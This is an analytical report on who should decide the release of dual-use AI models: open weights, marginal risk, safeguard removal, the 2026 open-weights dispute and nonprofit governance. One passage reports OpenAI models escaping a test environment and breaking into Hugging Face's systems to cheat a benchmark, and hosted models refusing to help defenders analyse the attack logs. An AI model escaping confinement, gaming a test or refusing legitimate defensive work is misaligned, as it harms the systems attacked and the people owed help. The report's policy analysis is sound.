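# Nonprofit, copyleft and community governance of dual-use AI model releases

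## What it means to release a dual-use model, and who can decide

A dual-use AI model can be used both for beneficial purposes and to cause serious harm. A model that helps a laboratory design vaccines may also help someone make a virus more dangerous, and a model that finds software flaws is as useful to an intruder as to the engineer who fixes them. The developer of such a model must choose whether to publish it, offer it as a service or keep it back. Companies make most of these choices today, and states increasingly intervene in them. Three other arrangements draw on charity law and the free-software movement. A nonprofit may earn money, but it may not distribute profits to owners and must follow its stated purpose. Copyleft is a licence condition that requires anyone who passes on a work, or a modified version of it, to do so under the same open terms. Community governance gives the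 people who build or use a model a say in its release.

Whether any of these suits a dangerous model depends first on what a developer actually hands over.

### Weights, code and data

An AI model uses numbers called weights to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. To set the weights, a developer runs training code on a large body of data, and the code adjusts them until the outputs meet the developer's objective. Large language models are trained on trillions of tokens (fragments of text), according to *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a study by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency.

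A developer can release a model's weights, code or data without releasing the others. The weights and a short program for running them are enough to use the model or to fine-tune it (train it a little further on new examples). The training code shows how the developer made the weights, and the data show what the model learned from. Someone who has the code and data but no weights must pay to train the model again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, estimates that this costs hundreds of millions of dollars for leading models. Arguments about dangerous releases centre on the weights because anyone who has them can use the model without paying to train it.

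The same review arranges the options on a scale. The table follows that scale and adds a column for the control the developer keeps.

| Option | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing | Everything | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted, through an app | Type requests into the provider's interface | Watch, limit, refuse, cut off, withdraw | Midjourney v7 |
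| Hosted, through an API (a channel for requests from other software) | Build the model into their own products | The same | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| Hosted, with fine-tuning | Adapt the model on the provider's computers | The same, though customers' training can weaken safeguards | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Weights published | Download, run and alter the model | Enforce a licence, if it can | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
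| Weights, data and code published, some uses forbidden | Study and rebuild the model as well | Enforce a licence, if it can | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Weights, data and code published, any use allowed | The same, for any purpose | Almost nothing | Olmo (Ai2) |

The three rows that begin with "hosted" are forms of hosted access, in which the provider keeps the weights on its own computers. A developer can also move along the scale in steps, which is called staged release, or give access only to users it has checked, which is called managed access.

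Not everyone can use a model as soon as its weights are published. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, distinguish release (whether a component is available) from access (whether people have the hardware, skill and documentation to use it). They calculated that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least eight specialised chips, which cost roughly $200,000 excluding servers, whereas small models derived from DeepSeek R1 ran on a personal computer. But cost is a weaker barrier than it looks. Users can rent the hardware, and, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, one well-equipped team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download.

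### Why nobody can take weights back

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the controls available to a provider that hosts a model: it can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, spot anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. These controls work because every request passes through the provider's computers. A downloaded copy runs elsewhere, so the developer loses all these controls over that copy and usually does not know it exists.

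If a developer discovers a month after publication that its model gives real help with a dangerous task, it can ask Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, to delete the files. That deters casual users, but anyone who has the files can upload them elsewhere or share them privately. Some releases never depended on a website. NTIA records that the French company Mistral distributed its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. The developer can also publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and a person who wants the dangerous ability has good reason to keep the original.

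The only safeguard that stays with the weights is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo it. *Can open weight models ever be safe*, by the European think tank CFG, counts thousands of versions on Hugging Face from which users have deliberately removed the refusals.

Very large models usually need commercial data centres, so legal demands on those centres still have some effect after release, more than they would for a model that fits on a laptop. Users also find ways around the safeguards on hosted models, but a host that notices one can block it for everyone the same day. Any rule about who decides on a release has to deal with the fact that a developer can publish a withheld model later but cannot take back a published one, whatever it learns afterwards. Waiting also holds up research and defensive work that people could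 have done with the model.

### What counts as dual use

The best-known legal definition comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that learns from broad data, generally without human labelling, contains at least tens of billions of parameters, works across a wide range of contexts, and performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks:

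- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks through automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities;
- evading human control through deception or concealment.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but its definition is still instructive. It covered models that someone "could easily" modify to reach the dangerous level, even if the developer had added safeguards. That is the right way to treat published weights, because users can remove the safeguards. The definition's size and breadth requirements are less useful now. They would exclude a specialised tool trained only on genetic sequences, however dangerous it was, so this report sets no minimum size for a "dual-use model".

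Biology has many such specialised tools. A model that predicts which mutations allow a virus to escape antibodies helps vaccine designers prepare for those mutations, but it could also help someone else decide which ones to seek. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's commentary on the scientific review of the same name, reports that 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those are fully open source. Only 3% of 375 tools surveyed had any safeguards. These figures describe the risk of misuse, not the number of actual attacks.

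The two uses are even closer in cybersecurity, because repairing a flaw and exploiting it both start with finding it. In spring 2026 the American company Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to its Claude Mythos Preview model, which could build complete attacks on its own. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By August the Chinese company Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model with similar abilities. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Z.ai's own figures also show a steep rise in offensive skill. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, up from its predecessor's 24.4,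 according to company documentation cited in KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

### Open-weight and open-source models

News reports often call any downloadable model "open source". Most such models are only open-weight: anyone may download the weights, whatever else the developer has published or withheld. An open-source model comes with much more. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, adopted its Open Source AI Definition 1.0 in 2024. Under it, everyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. To make those freedoms real, the developer must supply three things:

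- the parameters, including the weights;
- the complete source code for training and running the system;
- information about the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The third item does not include the training data themselves. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* defends this by arguing that training data are not equivalent to source code, since people who modify a trained model do not necessarily work from them. According to inno3's *Open Source and AI*, critics in the free-software movement, including the Free Software Foundation, think this concession leaves the freedoms without substance. The Linux Foundation, whose members include large technology companies, took a more permissive position, and the lowest class in its Model Openness Framework counts a model as open without training code or data.

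Leading developers do not accept even the Initiative's compromise. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the account of the data that the definition requires. Some models are fully open, including Olmo, from the American nonprofit Ai2. Researchers used Olmo's complete data and intermediate versions to insert new facts during training and observe when the model memorised or forgot them. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) cites this experiment as impossible with weights alone.

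The definition requires that a model be usable for "any purpose", so a developer that forbids weapons work in its licence has not released an open-source model. The definition expressly allows copyleft, the condition that modified versions carry the same terms. A developer may also leave hazardous material out of the training data, but the definition then requires it to describe what it filtered and publish the filtering code. A group with enough money could in principle use these disclosures to repeat the training with the material put back. Few groups have that money, and for most would-be attackers the published weights matter far more than the information needed to repeat the training.

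### Three questions behind the word "open"

"Open" is also ambiguous because, as the French consultancy inno3 observes, it can describe either a licence attached to an object or a way of organising work, which concerns who contributes, who decides and who benefits. People who argue about dangerous models switch between these meanings and give a single answer to three different questions.

An organisation's legal form, whether company, nonprofit or public body, determines who has the legal power to decide on release and to whom that person or board owes duties. The licence sets the terms on which others receive the model. Before the decision, a community may have a vote, a right to comment, or no say.

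Z.ai's two releases of summer 2026 show that the answers can vary independently. On 16 June the company published the weights of GLM-5.2. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai used the MIT licence (noze, *GLM-5.3*, 2026), a permissive licence that allows almost anything so long as users keep the copyright notice. A commercial company was using terms that came out of academic and volunteer software, and those terms gave outsiders no say over whether the release should happen.

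The same company acted differently two months later, when it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but delayed the weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Selected security partners tested the model before Z.ai released the weights on 28 August under a new licence. The licence permits local use, fine-tuning and commercial use, but an organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review before offering the model as a service to others, according to the Chinese outlet IT之家, in *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The terms were stricter, although the legal form had not changed. Outsiders had some influence, but Z.ai chose them and kept the final decision. Tse and colleagues present the episode as a good example of staged release, but several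 of them work at Z.ai, so this is partly the company's own account.

BigScience, a research collaboration, published BLOOM's weights, data and code but forbade certain uses, so its terms were stricter than those the company Z.ai chose for GLM-5.2. A charity could host a model and never publish it, or it could publish the model under the MIT license and lose control of the copies, as Z.ai did. Someone who proposes "a nonprofit" or "copyleft" as the remedy for dangerous releases has therefore answered only one of the three questions.

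### Five tests

We can use five tests to compare these arrangements with one another and with control by companies and states. The tests apply to models dangerous enough that publishing them might be a mistake. Whether it is depends partly on marginal risk, which is the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do.

1. **Can the arrangement refuse or delay a release?** Someone must control every copy of the weights, or have authority over those who do. Z.ai could delay GLM-5.3 because nobody else had it. Refusal also requires security, since a thief who copies the weights can publish them without anyone's consent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but doubted that data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

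2. **Do its incentives favour refusing when it should?** A developer that publishes gains users and reputation, while strangers bear most of the harm from misuse. The opposite error is possible as well: a company that sells hosted access profits from keeping its weights private even when publication would be safe. What matters is whether the people who decide lose anything by making the right choice.

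3. **Do its terms bind someone who means harm?** Licences work on people who fear a lawsuit or value their good name. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Meta's models, which Meta's licence prohibited, as evidence that legal terms give little practical security once weights are public. The review clause for GLM-5.3 reaches very large cloud companies and no criminal group.

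4. **Can it detect and reverse misuse later?** A host can do both, if it looks, at some cost to its users' privacy. A developer that has published weights must rely on indirect signs. Tse and colleagues suggest watching for abuse of comparable hosted models and tracking altered versions that appear on public websites, and they concede that neither closes the gap.

5. **Who can hold it to account?** Shareholders, regulators, courts, members of an association and the officials who supervise charities are all candidates, but each needs the right to act, enough information to know when, and a remedy. Published weights blur responsibility, because the person who made a model and the person who made it dangerous may never have met. They also limit the remedy. A court can fine a developer or compensate a victim after publication, but an order to withdraw the model will not reach the copies, so it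 matters a great deal whether anyone outside the developer can step in beforehand.

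## The arguments for and against publishing a dangerous model's weights

Most models cannot help anyone cause mass casualties or comparable damage, and few people object to publishing those. The dispute is about the models that might. In 2023, when downloadable models were much weaker, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues made an early case in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some future models might be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. They argued that developers could secure many of the benefits of openness in other ways, such as giving researchers controlled access.

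The argument for withholding a particular model has four premises:

1. The model makes grave harm much easier.
2. The models and tools people already have do not give the same help.
3. Safeguards on published weights do not hold against a determined user.
4. Withholding the weights would reduce the harm.

If all four premises are true, publishing the weights does damage that withholding them would prevent. The developer must still judge whether that damage outweighs what people lose by not having the weights, so a critic can accept every premise and reject the conclusion that they should be withheld.

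### Does the model make grave harm much easier?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks and measures whether a model can break into them unaided. The designers chose not to plant a way into the hardest network, Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

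OpenAI had already announced that it could not rule out its own "Critical" rating for Astra. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

An obvious objection is that the test was a simulation, not an attack on a real company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The missing safeguards matter a good deal for judging what a customer could do with OpenAI's hosted service, but much less for judging the risk of published weights, because an attacker would remove the safeguards anyway. The head start and the absence of defenders limit the result in both cases. Still, Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the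 UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre took the result seriously enough to tell organisations to reassess their resilience now.

Biology is harder to judge because nobody can test the whole path from a question to a weapon. Testers use substitutes, such as asking a model to write a laboratory protocol or work out why an experiment failed. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that models now outperform PhD-level experts at both tasks. Advice does not supply materials, equipment or practical skill, but troubleshooting is one of the things a beginner in a laboratory most lacks, so a model that can help with it removes at least one obstacle.

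A reassuring test result deserves less weight than an alarming one. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). That same month, Anthropic acknowledged that even after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced states develop weapons of mass destruction.

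### Marginal risk: what people can already do

A model that gives dangerous help may still change little if people can get the same help elsewhere, which is why marginal risk matters. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compared a release with both closed models and other technologies, and noted that it might lower a risk as well as raise it. The report also recorded a broad consensus that people should judge openness by marginal risk.

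OpenAI applied the idea in August 2025, when it published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, altered the larger model to bring out the most dangerous abilities they could. They then compared it with o3, a hosted OpenAI model, and with other developers' downloadable models:

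- On OpenAI's own biological tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on tacit laboratory knowledge and did worse on the rest.
- On tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the downloadable DeepSeek R1-0528.
- It fell short of human experts at correcting faulty protocols.

OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" level for biology, the point at which a model gives beginners meaningful help in making known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most of the biological tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored as well or nearly as well as gpt-oss.

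OpenAI was judging its own product, but one flaw in the comparison made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was. The researchers altered gpt-oss but not the rival downloadable models, so they probably understated what malicious users could do with those rivals. A downloadable model that is no more capable than o3 can still add risk, because OpenAI controls access to o3. The findings are also more than a year old and are weak evidence about the models that developers are publishing now.

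An example with invented numbers shows how the calculation works. Suppose that, with existing models and tools, the chance of a mass-casualty attack in any year is 1%, and that publishing a new model would raise it to 1.2%. The marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points a year. If an attack would kill 100,000 people, the release adds 200 expected deaths a year to the 1,000 expected without it. Now suppose another developer will publish an equally capable model four months later, whatever the first developer does. Withholding the first model then avoids the extra risk for only those four months, which prevents about 67 expected deaths.

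So the answer depends heavily on what we count as already available. Zhang points out that comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often difficult to establish. The baseline can mislead even careful developers. Suppose two developers each have a model that would raise the risk by 0.2 points, and each expects the other to publish tomorrow. Each calculates that its own release would add almost nothing, so both publish. The risk rises by 0.2 points, and neither developer attributes the increase to its own release.

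The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also objects that successive releases can add up to a substantial increase in total risk even if each increment looks acceptable. For example, if a rule allows any release that adds no more than 0.2 points to the current risk, ten developers who use the full allowance one after another will add 2 points in total.

| Release | Annual risk before | Annual risk after | Marginal risk | Total rise since the start |
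|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| 5th | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.2 points | 1.0 point |
| 10th | 2.8% | 3.0% | 0.2 points | 2.0 points |

Every release passes, but together they triple the risk. The rule fails because each release raises the baseline used to judge the next one. If each model instead raised the existing risk by a fifth, ten releases would take it from 1% to about 6.2%.

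A regulator could measure risk against a baseline set at a fixed date and cap the total increase. This would stop small increases from adding up without limit, but the tenth developer would be held responsible for risk added by the previous nine, even though withholding its model would not undo their releases. Defences may also have improved since the baseline date, in which case the old baseline would overstate the danger. A sensible assessment would report both the risk added by the new release and the total change since the baseline date.

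### Do safeguards on published weights hold?

A determined user can remove the safeguards from published weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that safeguards barely impeded the institute's testing. Defenders of open weights rarely dispute this, but they reply that hosted models are not secure either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* partly supports them, finding that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate. However, a host can fix a weakness for every user, which no one can do once the weights are published.

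A better objection is that an attack can be stopped at other points besides the model. For example, an attacker who wants a pathogen may need to order DNA, and the supplier can screen the order. The Safety Report lists such screening among the measures that make society more resilient, but finds little concrete evidence on how well most of these measures work against AI-assisted threats. The objection is therefore a stronger reason to invest in screening than to publish now and rely on screening that may not be in place.

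Developers can also try to weaken the dangerous ability, either by keeping material out of the training data or by changing the model afterwards. The Chinese company Moonshot AI says it measured and reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Even so, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it performed about as well as Anthropic's model on three simulated networks. Writing an exploit is only part of breaking into a network, so Moonshot may well have reduced one skill and left plenty of others for an attacker to use.

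### Would withholding reduce the harm?

One developer's restraint achieves little if someone else will soon publish an equally dangerous model. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most capable open-weight models are Chinese. An American company that withholds its weights therefore cannot keep similar abilities out of circulation for long. Hedlin wants the United States to develop safer open-weight models rather than leave the field to China. That argument supports publishing safe models but does not show that an American developer should publish a dangerous one.

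How long withholding weights remains useful depends on how far downloadable models lag behind the best hosted ones. In July 2026 AISI put the lag in cyber ability at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On short tasks that test single skills, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). On a simulated network it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). A full run on a simulated network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, against roughly $85 with either Claude model.

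A lag of a few months can still leave a wide gap in ability when the leading models improve suddenly, as they did in spring 2026. That July, AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 just before the company was due to publish its weights. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

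By December much of that advantage had gone. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November, matched Claude Mythos 5, a hosted model from June, on networks with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. AISI concluded that the lag had broadly held while the models anyone can download had become more capable. Measures of general ability show a similar lag, averaging about four months according to a figure from the research institute Epoch AI that Mozilla cites. If this continues, someone will publish a model with GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability during 2027, though AISI is unsure whether the gap will change.

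A delay of a few months is useful if defenders act during it. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which people with access to the best hosted models can find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tools without safeguards. Defenders with early access to Claude Mythos Preview used it this way, although finding a flaw helps only if the system's owner installs the repair. Four to seven months helps much less against a new pathogen, because a vaccine can take years to develop, make and distribute. In biology, withholding weights therefore does much more good if other developers withhold theirs too.

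### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026, American officials were considering limits on the use of Chinese open-weight models by US companies. The industry responded on 24 July with a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 230 companies and organisations eventually signed, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Mozilla. The signatories accept that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, but argue that restricting publication would be worse.

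The signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities" to detect and simulate attacks. They add that more people can examine a published model and find its faults. They also expect many firms to build on shared models and compete, which lowers prices and keeps customers from depending on one supplier. Finally, they warn that a few closed models create single points of failure, because one breach or hidden fault can affect everyone who relies on them.

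They gained a good example that same month, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reported that commercial hosted models refused on security grounds to analyse the attack logs, so Hugging Face's staff used open models they could run themselves. The episode shows that a hosted model can cause harm and that its safeguards can obstruct a legitimate defender. But a provider could have given Hugging Face special access after verifying its identity, so the episode does not show that everyone needed the same model.

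Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not signed, and some critics accused the company of wanting a ban. He replied that Anthropic had never advocated one and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and, at least for some uses, strengthen competition. But he rejected the assumption that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought it at least as likely to help attackers more.

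His main example was that a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly weaponise a pandemic virus with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He proposed mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. The results would show whether open models are more dangerous. He accepted that this would work only if China took part, and thought limited cooperation against biological weapons was possible because it is in China's interest too.

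The balance between attackers and defenders probably differs between cybersecurity and biology. In cybersecurity, a defender can run the same model on its own systems, find flaws first and send fixes to every user. But an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, and Zhang cites early polling in which experts leaned towards the view that attackers would gain more, at least in the short term. Defenders in biology have no equivalent of a software update, so the letter's security argument, which draws on experience with software, is much less persuasive for a model whose main danger is biological.

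Both sides had money at stake. Anthropic sells access to models whose weights it keeps, and free alternatives put pressure on its prices. Nvidia sells chips, and every additional model can increase demand for them. Microsoft and Amazon, which also signed, rent out computers that many customers use to run downloaded models. Axios observed that a company's business model helps predict its position, but OpenAI and Google signed even though they also sell mostly closed models. Mandatory testing would apply to Anthropic's own models, though a large company can afford it more easily than a small one. Amodei praised industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. Given these financial interests, the tests that AISI and CAISI ran are better evidence than either side's statements.

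Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source publishing software Drupal, supports open weights but accepts that a government might sometimes have to block a release. In *Responsibility follows control* he argues that it should do so only with clear evidence that the answer to both of these questions is yes:

- Would releasing the model make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with the closed models and other tools people can already use?
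- Would blocking the release meaningfully reduce that danger, and not merely shift access to another country or distribution channel?

He uses "catastrophic" to mean mass casualties or comparable damage to whole systems, which excludes ordinary fraud and abuse. For all other harms, he would put duties on whoever controls the relevant choice. Developers would test models, product builders would limit what a model can do without approval, and users would answer for deliberate misuse. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had crossed his threshold, but he thought it "just a matter of time". AISI's December results show downloadable models getting closer to that threshold in cybersecurity, but not that anyone could use one to cause a catastrophe by attacking defended systems.

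Buytaert's questions are largely about the same issues as the premises of the argument for withholding, but he puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to block the release. If Krueger is right that tests can reveal danger but never establish safety, this rule will sometimes allow the release of a model whose danger nobody had managed to show, and nobody can recall it afterwards. Requiring developers to prove their models safe would instead stop almost every release of a capable model.

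The burden of proof need not be the same for everyone. Buytaert is setting limits on governments, which can use force and can abuse a power to forbid publication. A developer that delays releasing its own model coerces nobody, so it can reasonably do so on weaker evidence.

### The argument from concentrated power

If developers withhold the most dangerous models, a few organisations control them, and some people think that is the greater danger. Alex Gladstein, who helps activists use AI through his work with the Human Rights Foundation, makes this case in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, 2026). He imagines a dissident who needs to plan a protest overnight. If she uses a hosted model, the provider can read her requests, a government can demand them, and a spy can steal them. She may also be unable to subscribe, because hosted services generally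 require a card from a bank the provider trusts. If she runs an open-weight model on her own computer, she doesn't have to send her requests to anyone.

The market for hosted models is concentrated. Three providers account for roughly 88% of US enterprises' use of AI through APIs in their working products, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). Its author works for Reflection, an AI company that signed the July letter.

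One reply is that the dissident needs a private, competent assistant, not a model that can break into a hardened network. Many of the best examples of open AI are similarly harmless. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for te reo Māori, and East African farmers diagnosing cassava disease with a model that fits on a phone. None of these people would lose anything if developers withheld a few dangerous models.

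This reply works only while developers can separate useful abilities from dangerous ones. Gladstein reports that models small enough to run on a phone are too weak for the assistants activists need, so they have reason to want larger ones. Zhang observes that the skills in biology, chemistry and programming that make leading models valuable also seem to make them dangerous. If that remains true, a rule against publishing dangerous models will also block publication of the best ones, and the public will always have to rent them. Amodei mentions research on training models in separable parts, which might ease the conflict.

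Publication also helps the people Gladstein fears, because a security ministry can download the same weights as a dissident and run them on far more computers. But Amodei thinks the most dangerous model may be one that an authoritarian state trains in secret, and withholding weights elsewhere would not prevent that.

Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, criticises both industry camps for leaving corporate power in place. Publishing a model's weights transfers real power to users, who can then run and alter the model without its maker's permission. But it does not give them the chips, data and money to train the next model, and the company that does train it can decide not to publish its weights. Users of open-weight models therefore still depend on a few companies' decisions, unless someone else has the right to make or overrule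 those decisions.

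## Nonprofit status: what the legal form changes

One proposed remedy for dependence on a few companies is to let an organisation with no owners to enrich decide on releases.

American law bars a nonprofit from distributing profits to anyone who controls it, such as directors, officers and members, as Hwang and Lund (2025) explain in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*. The organisation cannot have shareholders, but it can sell access to a model, pay its engineers salaries and end the year with a surplus, which it must put back into its work.

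A nonprofit's founding documents state its purpose, and the directors must pursue it with reasonable care and without favouring their own interests. A charity is a nonprofit whose purpose the law recognises as benefiting the public, such as education or medical research. The wording of the purpose matters a good deal for a dual-use model, because "to advance open science" and "to reduce the risk of pandemics" are both charitable purposes but could lead the same board to opposite decisions about releasing its weights.

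### Who enforces the purpose

Shareholders can vote out a company's directors or sue them on the company's behalf, and they have a reason to because their own money is at stake. Nobody in a nonprofit is in that position, so overseeing the directors falls mainly to the state attorney general. According to Hwang and Lund, attorney general offices generally lack the resources and incentives to monitor nonprofits closely.

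Lott, Boris and colleagues (2016), in *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector*, surveyed the offices that regulate charities in 2013 and 2014. They counted about 355 staff across 48 states and other jurisdictions, and 31% of the jurisdictions had less than one full-time post. The United States has about 1.3 million nonprofits. The offices most often pursued fundraising abuses (62%), while 36% named governance, which would cover a reckless model release. They usually settled matters by letter or agreement, although most could also go to court. The figures are old, but they describe offices set up to protect donations and give no evidence that the staff could assess a biological model.

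### Three similar legal forms

People often describe three other arrangements as if they were nonprofits. A public benefit corporation is a company with shareholders whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. Its board can turn down a profitable release without breaching its duty, but shareholders who dislike the decision can replace the board. A purpose trust holds property for a purpose instead of for named people. One holds the clothing company Patagonia's voting shares. A foundation-owned company, such as the brewer Carlsberg, is an ordinary business in which a nonprofit foundation holds a controlling stake.

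| Form | Who can receive profits | Who controls the organisation | Who can enforce the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | Nobody who controls it | Directors, who often choose their own successors | Mainly the attorney general |
| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders | Directors whom shareholders elect | Shareholders, in Delaware only those with a large enough stake |
| Purpose trust | Whoever the trust's terms allow | Trustees | The attorney general if the purpose is charitable, otherwise a person whom the trust document or a court names |
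| Foundation-owned company | The foundation and any other shareholders | The foundation, through its votes | The court or agency that supervises the foundation |

Directors of a public benefit corporation have a legal duty to consider its purpose. An early draft of Schröder and Thomsen's *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* therefore overstates the difference when it contrasts such a corporation's purpose with a foundation's, which it calls legally binding. The directors' duty is weak in practice because only shareholders can enforce it, and they may be pressing for the release. Both OpenAI and Anthropic combine a public benefit corporation with another body meant to guard its purpose.

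### Does the economic case extend to safety?

The best-known explanation of why nonprofits exist comes from a 1980 article by the legal scholar Henry Hansmann. He described a problem he called contract failure, in which customers cannot check what they are buying, so an ordinary contract does not protect them. Suppose a woman pays for her father's care home but cannot see how many staff work at night. The owner of a for-profit home can cut the night shift and keep the savings, while a nonprofit's manager cannot take them as profit and so has less reason to make the cut. If the woman understands this, she will prefer the nonprofit.

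Hwang and Lund accept part of this but point out that nonprofits also control breweries and furniture makers, whose products customers can judge easily. They think a sincere purpose also guides managers and motivates staff, which partly makes up for the lack of shareholders. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) goes further and denies that nonprofits are generally more trustworthy. It argues that comparing what nonprofit and for-profit managers would gain from cheating is the wrong method. One reason to agree is that a nonprofit manager who gains little by cheating may also lose little if caught.

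Hansmann's argument is about protecting customers, but the people harmed by a dangerous model have usually bought nothing from its developer. They cannot take their business elsewhere, and the model's users may prefer a version without safeguards, so no market rewards a nonprofit for protecting strangers. The argument fits donors better, because a donor who pays for safety testing needs some assurance that it happens. Ellman (1982), in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, criticised Hansmann for treating donors and customers alike. But assurance for donors helps potential victims only if donors care about them.

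One part of the theory still applies, because directors who cannot share in the profits have less to gain from a release that makes money and endangers others. But publishing weights often makes no money. A charity with no hosted service to sell lacks a company's commercial reason to keep its weights private, so removing the profit motive can make a developer more willing to publish.

### The argument for nonprofit developers, and the pressures that remain

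The case for nonprofit developers starts with the influence investors have over companies. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms take board seats in the start-ups they fund, which gives them influence over budgets, senior appointments and any sale of the company. At the software company NetScaler, one such firm ended up with 60% of the shares and the founder with 3%. Investors who need a return have reason to want a product on the market. A nonprofit has no shareholders to lose money if its board holds back a model for years. Its directors can also lawfully give up revenue to serve its purpose.

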